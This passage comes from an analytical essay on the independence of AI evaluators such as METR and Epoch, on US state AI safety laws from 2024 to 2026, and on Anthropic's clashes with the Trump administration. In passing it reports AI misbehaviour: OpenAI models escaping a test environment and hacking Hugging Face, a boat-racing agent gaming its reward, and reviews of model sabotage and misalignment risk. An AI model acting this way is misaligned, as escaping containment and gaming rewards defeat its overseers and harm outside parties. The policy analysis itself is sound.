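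The companies have generally kept some control over what METR publishes. Lucas Sato, a METR researcher, said that METR had redacted some details from its report on OpenAI's GPT-5 model, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning, but that this did not affect the conclusions or tone. In March 2026 METR (2026) checked five passages that Anthropic had removed from a public report on sabotage by its models, along with the reasons for removing them. Two months later, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company could cut non-public information or withdraw at any point, so one that disliked the direction of the exercise could have left, although all four stayed.

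### Two verdicts on Anthropic

METR published two substantial judgements of Anthropic within about two weeks in autumn 2026, under rather different terms.

The first concerned misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In August, Anthropic had raised its rating of the resulting risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of that rating on October 20, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling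 out misalignment". They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that the company had left out of its public report.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speed-up came from AI. If AI helps build its successors, dangerous capabilities might arrive before anyone has prepared for them. METR's staff spent over eleven weeks on it. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate, and guessed that AI accounted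 for about 80% of the current acceleration.

| | October 20 review | November 5 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risk from misaligned models | Speed of Anthropic's AI research |
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Internal data and about fifteen staff interviews |
| What Anthropic could do | Veto publication or cut any part | Cut any non-public information |
| What Anthropic cut | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
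| What METR could disclose | That there were no cuts, only minor changes of wording and method | That there were cuts, and whether its findings depended on them |
| Main conclusion | Risk was probably low | Progress was probably about twice as fast |

Anthropic cut nothing from METR's October review, even though it had a veto, but cut a great deal from the November assessment, over which it had weaker rights. This is probably because METR had learned much more by November. The October review relied on a single document, while the November assessment used training data that competitors would want to see. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts on competitive grounds but admitted that they made METR's work harder to check. METR thought that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

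METR has been willing to challenge Anthropic's claims. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and conceded that the company might have exceeded two overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same kind of risk, and expected Anthropic to revise the public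 version.

On the other hand, both autumn verdicts matched Anthropic's view that the risk was low. They may have been right, but a sceptic would expect the same result from an evaluator that wanted to come back next year. The hardest test would be telling the public that a company was wrong to call its risk low, and METR has not yet faced it. The finding about speed is not obviously against Anthropic's interests either. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may be pleased to hear that its models are improving twice as fast as before.

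METR thus seems fairly independent in its conclusions but depends heavily on companies for its evidence. Its freedom to announce what Anthropic had cut was very valuable because readers knew how much they were taking on trust, but it did not let anyone else check its conclusions. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody can develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement.

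Meanwhile METR's standing has risen. When Dario Amodei promised in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, he named METR as an example. By October six METR employees had desks, company equipment and internal tools there, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate on September 30 about an incident involving OpenAI's agents. An Associated Press story, which Scripps News ran as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), called METR an "independent monitoring group". But *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that political opponents were by then attacking evaluators for their ties to effective altruism.

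Access to companies probably helped METR get a hearing in Washington, since few other outsiders could talk about the internal use of AI from experience. But senators had an alarming incident to investigate and needed technical witnesses, so they might well have called METR even if it had only tested public models.

### What OpenAI's money did to FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did a much worse job of handling a tie to a company. In November 2024 it released FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems, of which leading models could solve fewer than 2%. On December 20 OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%. At about the same time, Epoch updated its paper to acknowledge that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

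OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them, with their solutions. Readers of the original paper didn't know this, and neither did many of the mathematicians who had written the problems. Six of them told Carina Hong, then a Stanford doctoral student, that they hadn't known about OpenAI's exclusive access, and most weren't sure they would have contributed if they had. The arrangement became more widely known in January 2025, when an Epoch contractor complained about it on LessWrong.

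Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. This was a fairly weak safeguard, since OpenAI was about to advertise its score, but there is no evidence that it broke the agreement.

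Epoch then published a fuller account, which said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. Epoch would hold back the solutions to about 50 so that it could check whether a model did suspiciously well on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had seen. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 and published a score of about 10%, much lower than its sponsor had reported. The gap did not prove cheating, because OpenAI had used more computing power and possibly a different version of the model.

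OpenAI's money seems to have done less damage than Epoch's secrecy about it. If Epoch had disclosed the funding in time, mathematicians could have decided whether to work for OpenAI, and readers could have treated the o3 score with more caution. METR's November terms were better in this respect because they let METR reveal that the company had restricted it. The scandal did not ruin Epoch's reputation among specialists. METR's main measure of Anthropic's progress in 2026 was Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch had designed.

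### When Anthropic's wealth funds its judges

Anthropic's employees may soon be among the biggest donors to the field that evaluates their employer. In January 2026, Dario Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that all the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, that staff had promised shares worth billions of dollars to charity, and that the company had committed to matching the staff donations. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a more recent "5% stock contribution" by the company to a public benefit fund, which Amodei listed among the costly things Anthropic had done for safety. Anthropic has also filed to go public, which would make it much easier for donors to turn their shares into grants.

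Much of this wealth could go to causes such as global health. But many early employees came from effective altruism and care about AI risk, and even a small share of the money would be large by the field's standards. If a founder with $5 billion in shares kept the pledge and gave a tenth of the donations to AI safety, the field would receive $400 million, more than Open Philanthropy had given it in total by 2023.

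An evaluator that relied on such gifts would have two reasons to be lenient with Anthropic, even if no one at the company pressured it. It would not want to annoy its donors. And if the donors or their foundations still held Anthropic shares, a damaging report could reduce the money available for next year's grants.

METR's ban on donations from company employees covers the simplest case. How it applies is less clear when an employee leaves Anthropic and keeps the shares, or gives to a general fund whose managers then choose METR. METR already accepts grants from pooled funds, including those of Longview Philanthropy. If most of the money for AI safety eventually comes from Anthropic shares, avoiding that money altogether may become very difficult, and smaller groups without $71 million in commitments may not try.

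If evaluators instead refused all money from people who had worked at AI companies, they would lose some of the donors who understand the problem best and care most about it. Some of that money might also pay for work that embarrasses Anthropic. But donors may mostly choose critics whose criticism they can tolerate, which would be another case of industrial selection.

### Would the proposed remedies work?

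Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and it would have prevented most of the harm in the FrontierMath affair. Evaluators could start by copying the disclosure rules of older fields. Bak-Coleman points out that the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months, while the AI Evaluator Forum's checklist covers only whether evaluators work for the company at the time. He also wants evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies.

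People may not discount advice enough after learning that the adviser has a conflict of interest. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked volunteers to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Advisers exaggerated when they earned more for high estimates, and exaggerated even more when they had to disclose this incentive. The volunteers did not correct for this enough. Professional evaluators have reputations to protect and may behave better than advisers in a laboratory, but disclosure alone is a weak defence.

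Recusal would go further by keeping the conflicted person away from the decision. METR's evaluator who was discussing a job at Anthropic could have sat out the assessment, or at least its conclusions. Similarly, when American heart associations write medical guidelines, experts with relevant company ties may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. Recusal is difficult in AI because so many of the qualified people know each other. If Gyges is right about how an auditor's rules would apply, METR might have to recuse itself entirely. It would be more practical to start by excluding people who are discussing a job at the company, recently worked there or have close relatives there.

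Evaluators disagree about whether companies should pay them. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lets companies pay evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings and the evaluators have no other significant business with the company. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair compensation for their work, as in more established industries. Payment from companies would free evaluators from relying on donors but make them want repeat business. A pooled fund could remove that incentive if all the companies paid into it and someone else chose the evaluators. Pooling donations helps much less if the donors all own shares in the same company, because their interests stay the same.

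Governments can fund this work instead. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) puts British funding at about £100 million until 2030 and American funding at $10 million for 2024/2025. METR later raised seven times the American amount in six months. Publicly funded evaluators don't rely on donors, though ministers can cut their budgets or lose interest. They still need companies to give them access. The early institutes had no regulatory powers, and their close relationship with industry led some analysts to doubt their impartiality too.

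Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this standard reasonably well. The operational part is harder to meet for a team that works in Anthropic's offices, on Anthropic's equipment, for as long as Anthropic allows. A law that gave evaluators a right to the evidence, and let someone other than the company decide what to redact, would make them more independent than another donor would.

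## AI safety bills with and without company support, 2024 to 2026

Only a legislature can give evaluators a right like that. Since 2024, AI safety advocates have asked several American states for laws on frontier AI. Their bills are a fairly good test of whether advocates need the industry's consent, because the large companies took positions on them and often disagreed with each other.

| Bill | Main duties | Company positions | Outcome |
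|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Follow a safety plan, be able to shut models down, answer in court for catastrophes | OpenAI, Google and Meta against; xAI for; Anthropic mildly for, after amendments | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Anthropic for; OpenAI lobbied against | Signed, September 2025 |
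| RAISE Act, New York | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | OpenAI and Anthropic for the final version | Signed, December 2025 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits | OpenAI for | Signed, July 2026 |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California | Standards for independent assessors and a register of AI auditors | OpenAI for, on the day of signing; software trade group against | Signed, September 2026 |

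### How SB 1047 reached the governor

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, which tells the supporters' side, traces his interest partly to local salons where researchers, founders and activists talked about AI. Three groups co-sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped write and promote it. Two were the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction, and Encode Justice (now Encode), which teenagers had founded to give young people a say on AI. The third, Economic Security Project Action, was an ordinary progressive group that wanted a public computing cluster for academics and got one written into the bill.

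The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn their models off. The attorney general could have held them liable if a model they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

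No big technology company supported California's SB 1047 at first. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that every major AI company, including Anthropic, was lobbying against the bill or belonged to a trade group that was. Anthropic then offered its support in return for amendments, and the legislature made many of them in August. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* explains that a board inside an existing agency replaced the planned regulator. The legislature also removed the attorney general's power to sue over careless practices before they had caused or threatened any harm. Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the result was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill", and that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though Anthropic was not certain.

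OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was also building frontier models, supported it. The Assembly passed it 49 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 9, so advocates did not need the industry's consent to get a bill through the legislature.

### Attacks on the sponsors

Opponents paid close attention to who was behind the bill. Fortune (2024) reported that in July 2024 Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, responded to a list of the bill's EA-affiliated supporters with "EA just doing EA things". The same month Pirate Wires (2024), a technology publication, revealed that Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sold AI safety compliance tools and might have gained customers from the bill.

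This was a reasonable complaint, since people who help write an auditing requirement shouldn't own a company that might sell the audits. Hendrycks said a week later that he would divest. Astral Codex Ten puts the equity he gave up at about $20 million, which suggests that he wasn't trying to profit from the bill.

Dean Ball, then a researcher at the free-market Mercatus Center, made the most detailed case about the funding behind SB 1047. He wrote in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* that the Center for AI Safety had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy and had drafted the bill "in all but name". A housing group had already received $500,000 from Open Philanthropy when it sponsored one of Wiener's earlier bills. Ball also borrowed Richard Ngo's phrase "structurally power-seeking" to describe the AI safety community. Another opponent, Brian Chau,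 wrote in the newsletter From the New World that the donors linked to the bill's authors also included Sam Bankman-Fried, who was by then in prison for fraud.

Ball established that the field's money and expertise had helped to produce the bill, but the claim that almost nobody outside effective altruism wanted it is much weaker. Fortune (2024) reported that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than a hundred Hollywood stars supported it. Astral Codex Ten cites a poll, worded jointly by both sides, in which Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%, though most respondents had presumably never heard of the bill or of Open Philanthropy before the poll.

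Some opponents also called the bill an attempt at regulatory capture by the big AI companies, even though OpenAI, Google and Meta lobbied against it. The fight improved the field's reputation with at least one audience, socialist magazines. According to Astral Codex Ten, these magazines might have dismissed AI safety advocates as industry stooges, but they covered the bill quite sympathetically after seeing who opposed it.

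### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky. He said it might miss dangerous small models while giving the public "a false sense of security". He did not mention effective altruism or anyone's funding. Astral Codex Ten considers his objection a pretext, because neither side had wanted the bill to cover small models.

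There are several other possible explanations for Newsom's veto. He had told a conference that month that he wanted to "maintain our dominance" in technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress had asked him not to sign. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* points to Ron Conway, a large donor close to both Newsom and Pelosi, and to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had hired one of the governor's confidants as a lobbyist. CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, reports that observers attributed the veto to industry lobbying and opposition from members of Congress. The political scientist Thad Kousser told KQED that an official who can't judge the technology, and hears many companies call a bill dangerous, may find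 a veto safer.

The attacks on effective altruism may have contributed indirectly to the veto. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that the bill focused on hypothetical existential risks and neglected harms AI was already causing. Newsom, in his veto message, praised bills about "specific, known risks". But critics of existential risk had been saying this for years, and Lofgren could have agreed with them without knowing who funded the bill's sponsors. The EA links were probably a minor cause of the veto. They gave technology investors a useful argument against the bill, but most of those investors would have opposed it anyway.

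### The weaker bills that became law

The next bill supports this judgement. Wiener returned with SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. Encode and an Economic Security group were again co-sponsors, and the Secure AI Project, another safety nonprofit, had replaced the Center for AI Safety. The bill's content had changed far more than its sponsors. According to Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025), Wiener had tailored the bill to win Newsom's support. The California Governor's Office (2025) said the bill responded to recommendations from a group of academics and experts whom Newsom had convened.

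SB 53 is mostly about disclosure. Companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). They must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law has no equivalent of SB 1047's shutdown requirement or its special liability for catastrophes. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped them. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, says lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill.

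Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, and Meta called it a positive step after he signed. OpenAI had lobbied against the bill. It had announced that it would sign the European Union's code of practice and had agreed to let the federal government test its models. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to avoid duplicating such commitments by treating companies that had made them as already compliant (OpenAI, 2025). Newsom signed the bill anyway, so OpenAI's opposition was not enough to stop it. The effect of Anthropic's endorsement is less clear, because the bill had also become mild enough for a cautious governor to sign without it.

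New York's RAISE Act followed much the same path. Alex Bores sponsored it in the Assembly, and Encode worked on the bill. The industry's super PAC later spent heavily to defeat Bores's campaign for Congress. In June 2025 the legislature passed a version that prohibited companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a version much closer to California's law. It dropped the prohibition and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million, though it requires companies to report incidents sooner than California does. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

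In both states, legislators passed a strong bill over the objections of large companies, and a governor eventually signed a weaker one. Governors may care more than legislators about keeping employers in the state, and one person is easier to lobby than a majority of two chambers. The industry's consent therefore seems to have mattered more for what was in the laws than for whether a state passed one.

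Illinois went further in July 2026. Its law requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), and the first are due in 2028. OpenAI supported it, although the audits were among the things that California had removed from SB 53 less than a year before. (David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, had meanwhile blamed Anthropic for the spread of state laws.)

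### OpenAI changes its mind

In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's global affairs chief supported state laws on the grounds that states copying one another's laws would create a national standard that Congress could later adopt (Lehane, 2026). This approach, which he called "reverse federalism", requires states to keep to a few common duties, and he warned them against "policy creep". A company that expects regulation anyway can gain a lot from having the same rules everywhere.

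Events may have mattered more. In July 2026 two of OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. A month later OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor new models during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" against smaller competitors but might be necessary. OpenAI itself had warned Newsom a year earlier that start-ups often can't absorb compliance costs.

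In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on September 9, Lehane (2026) endorsed several bills, including two auditing bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. He said that OpenAI had reconsidered some bills after the recent jump in AI's capabilities. Pressure from its own staff may also have contributed. The post lists SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported", which describes the company's behaviour in 2025 too favourably.

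Newsom signed both auditing bills the same day. OpenAI endorsed them after both houses had voted, so its endorsement can't have got them through the legislature, and it came very late to influence the governor. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 813 records support from several AI safety organisations and opposition from several technology trade associations, so the bill became law with the field's support and without the industry's early consent. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, says in its *Open Letter* that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no corporate donations.

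Companies had little to fear from California's AI auditing legislation. SB 813 sets up a "voluntary flexible framework" for independent assessors, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Assessors must show expertise and independence from the companies they assess. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors by 2029 and bars anyone not on it from carrying out certain audits. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected to a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing.

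An earlier version of SB 813 would have given developers civil immunity for harms caused by a model if a private body had certified the model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). McNerney's summary of the final law lists no such immunity. Negotiation can evidently also make a bill less favorable to the industry.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

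While SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to nonprofits that had criticised the company. NBC News counted at least seven recipients. OpenAI sent the subpoenas as part of its defence against a lawsuit by Musk, who was trying to stop it from restructuring as a more conventional company.

In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. In October, Calvin wrote on X that OpenAI had demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. The demands also covered SB 53. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog group, the Midas Project, said that OpenAI wanted to know every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

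Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief in support of Musk's case, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups opposing it. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only suggested ways to harmonise the bill with other standards. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode, which had also criticised xAI. Johnston said much the same of the Midas Project, and that he would have been happy to answer questions about its funding if OpenAI had asked.

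OpenAI had some reason to ask about Musk's money, since he had helped to fund one recipient of its requests, the Future of Life Institute. But it didn't need a list of journalists to ask about funding, and it is hard to see what messages about a California safety bill could reveal about Musk's motives.

There is little evidence that the subpoenas silenced anyone for long. Calvin kept quiet about his until Newsom had signed SB 53, because he didn't want to distract from the bill. Encode refused to hand over documents and went on lobbying. Johnston continued to criticise OpenAI, but said that insurers had refused to cover his group because of the dispute. Such problems are more dangerous to a group with a few employees than to OpenAI. Other groups may have decided not to criticise the company at all, and they would have had no reason to announce it.

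### Preemption and the Great American AI Act

Most of the industry wants Congress to override the state laws. According to Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, it has consistently demanded a single national framework, arguing that 50 different regimes would slow American companies down and help China.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Child safety groups, labour unions, AI safety advocates and populist Republicans campaigned against the moratorium, and the Senate removed it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because a compromise had just collapsed and senators had little to gain by voting to keep a provision that was bound to fail. Still, an alliance with many members who had no ties to technology companies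 had defeated a measure those companies badly wanted.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI safety advocacy group in Washington, then argued against a weak national law. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes the California experts' report, which warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and cited how tobacco companies had misled the public.

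In mid-2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had opposed SB 1047, published a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. According to Leicht's *The Flood*, the draft would have turned the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI into federal law and made them easier to enforce. It would also have strengthened the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and given it more money. In return, the states would have lost many of their powers over AI development. OpenAI praised many of the draft's provisions.

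ARI attacked the draft with advertisements against Trahan that linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One advertisement ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. According to Leicht, the campaign did not mention the draft's safety provisions.

Leicht thinks the groups opposing the draft had two reasons. They expected a better offer as more states passed laws and voters paid more attention to AI, so accepting a deal too early would waste their growing strength. They also depended on the alliance that had beaten the moratorium. A union or child safety group in that alliance would gain little from rules about frontier models and lose a great deal if Congress stopped the states from regulating chatbots or automated hiring. Another reason to worry about preemption is that if Congress barred the states from acting and then failed to update its own law,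 rules written in 2026 might still apply to models released in 2036.

Leicht, who liked the draft, accepts that these were reasonable choices but thinks they did a lot of harm. A politician who cares about frontier safety and is willing to make concessions for it may now say nothing, having seen what happened to Trahan. He blames ARI less than the field's lack of variety. Only a few safety groups have experienced staff and working campaign organisations, so when one of them takes a risk, the whole field is exposed to it. He would prefer several competing organisations, including some that conservatives or pro-technology moderates could work with.

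The weakness of Leicht's argument is that he expected the draft to fail anyway, so the damage lies in future bills that nobody will propose, and he names no politician who has been put off. ARI's bet that waiting would bring a better offer also looked quite good by September, when OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory safety requirements, though a better offer is only useful if it eventually gets enough votes. Leicht is more persuasive about the advertisements. ARI could have rejected the bargain and still told voters about the safety provisions in it, and its silence about them could make officials who had read the draft trust it less.

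ARI's position in this episode is also hard to explain by industry ties alone. ARI belongs to the same network as Public First, a political group that Anthropic has funded, yet it attacked a draft that OpenAI liked and that gave the industry the preemption it had long wanted.

### Who gives regulators evidence

Federal agencies also make rules, usually after inviting public comment. If companies know the most about AI, they might overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can check, which legal scholars call information capture. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract every source each comment cited, then compared comments of equal length.

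Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. Civil society groups cited about 2.3 times as many and universities 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited more laws and government documents than the businesses did.

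The researchers also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, but found no reliable difference. Self-citation was common among all types of commenter, but 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55% of it. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society organisations and ten were businesses. So the risk of commenters giving regulators mainly their own research comes from a few prolific organisations, including nonprofits.

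These results count against one version of the capture theory, in which companies win by submitting the most evidence. They are much weaker evidence about who wins, because the study did not measure whether any comment changed a rule. Earlier research on other subjects found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. A company whose chief executive can meet a minister or a governor may not need to cite much evidence. "Civil society" also covers far more than the AI safety field, so the figures can't show whether safety groups in particular cite better evidence or get more attention from officials for it.

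## Anthropic and the Trump administration, October 2025 to August 2026

Among those worried about AI safety, Anthropic had the most reason to expect a hearing in Washington. By October 2025 it had a defence agreement worth up to $200 million, models running on classified networks and revenue of about $7 billion a year. It also wanted the government to regulate companies like itself. Over the next ten months it had many meetings with officials, some of whom also tried to drive it out of federal contracting.

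### Jack Clark's essay and David Sacks's reply

Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, gave a talk at a conference in Berkeley and published it in October 2025 as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He compared humanity to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds that they are real creatures. He recalled a 2016 experiment at OpenAI in which an AI learned to play a boat-racing game. The AI drove its boat in circles to keep hitting the same high-scoring barrel, setting the boat on fire and never finishing the race. Clark thought language models had the same problem, because they pursue whatever their training rewards, which may not be what their developers want. He also worried that AI systems were starting to write parts of the code for their successors.

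His proposals were mild. He wanted the public to force AI companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. But he also predicted a crisis and said that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could interpret as a strategy of using a crisis to pass stronger policies.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held it "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

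The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called this "perplexing" because Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. He compared AI transparency rules to labels on food and medicine. The argument became openly partisan after Reid Hoffman, LinkedIn's co-founder and a major Democratic donor, defended Anthropic. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that Sacks then accused the company of trying to "backdoor Woke AI" through Democratic states.

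Dario Amodei replied a week after Sacks's first post, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He listed Anthropic's government work, its praise for Trump's AI Action Plan and a "good conversation" with Trump at an energy summit. He also cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found Claude less politically biased than most big competitors' models. But he stood by Anthropic's support for SB 53, California's disclosure law.

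### Would Anthropic's rules hurt its rivals?

Sacks is right only if the rules Anthropic wanted would burden its competitors more than Anthropic itself, and Anthropic wanted them for that reason.

Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, which exempts nearly all the start-ups that Sacks said he was defending. Companies slightly above the threshold have a stronger objection. If complying cost every company $5 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of it. Anthropic would have spent about 0.07% in October 2025 and less than 0.01% by August 2026, when its revenue was running at $65 billion a year (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Anthropic also already published a safety policy, so a law requiring companies to publish one cost it very little.

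Some of Anthropic's other proposals fit the charge better. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic asked for strict export controls. Keeping advanced chips out of China handicaps Chinese developers, whose cheap downloadable models compete with Claude, and it costs Anthropic little because the company doesn't sell chips. Amodei could answer that Anthropic gave up significant revenue when it refused to sell AI services to Chinese-controlled companies. A rule that made developers monitor how people use their models would be hardest on those who release models for anyone to download, since they can't see how people use the models after downloading them.

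The best argument for Sacks is that warnings about AI help a company known for being careful, so Anthropic's staff can sincerely favour rules that also suit the company. 404 Media thought many of the industry's critics would agree with Sacks up to this point. It added that Sacks and Elon Musk had found a much better way to shape regulation in their own favour, by working for the president.

On the other side, Clark and Amodei wrote about the burning boat in 2016, years before Anthropic existed. Anthropic also sells to tens of thousands of start-ups, so it would lose customers if regulation ruined them. If these laws protected the leading companies, the other leaders would probably have welcomed them, but OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the stricter SB 1047. Anthropic itself got SB 1047 weakened before giving it lukewarm support, which suggests it was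 more worried about being sued than intent on burdening its competitors with paperwork. Sacks also exaggerated Anthropic's part in the state laws. Nonprofits sponsored the Californian bills, and legislators passed the strictest one without much help from the company.

Anthropic's public statements can't establish its motives, since a sincere company and a cynical one would publish much the same things. Its actions are more informative when following its principles would hurt its business, or when a rule would hurt it more than its rivals. In those cases, a company that cared only about regulatory capture could be expected to abandon its position.

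### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms had always prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon had still granted the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California recounts this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the two sides disputed little of it.

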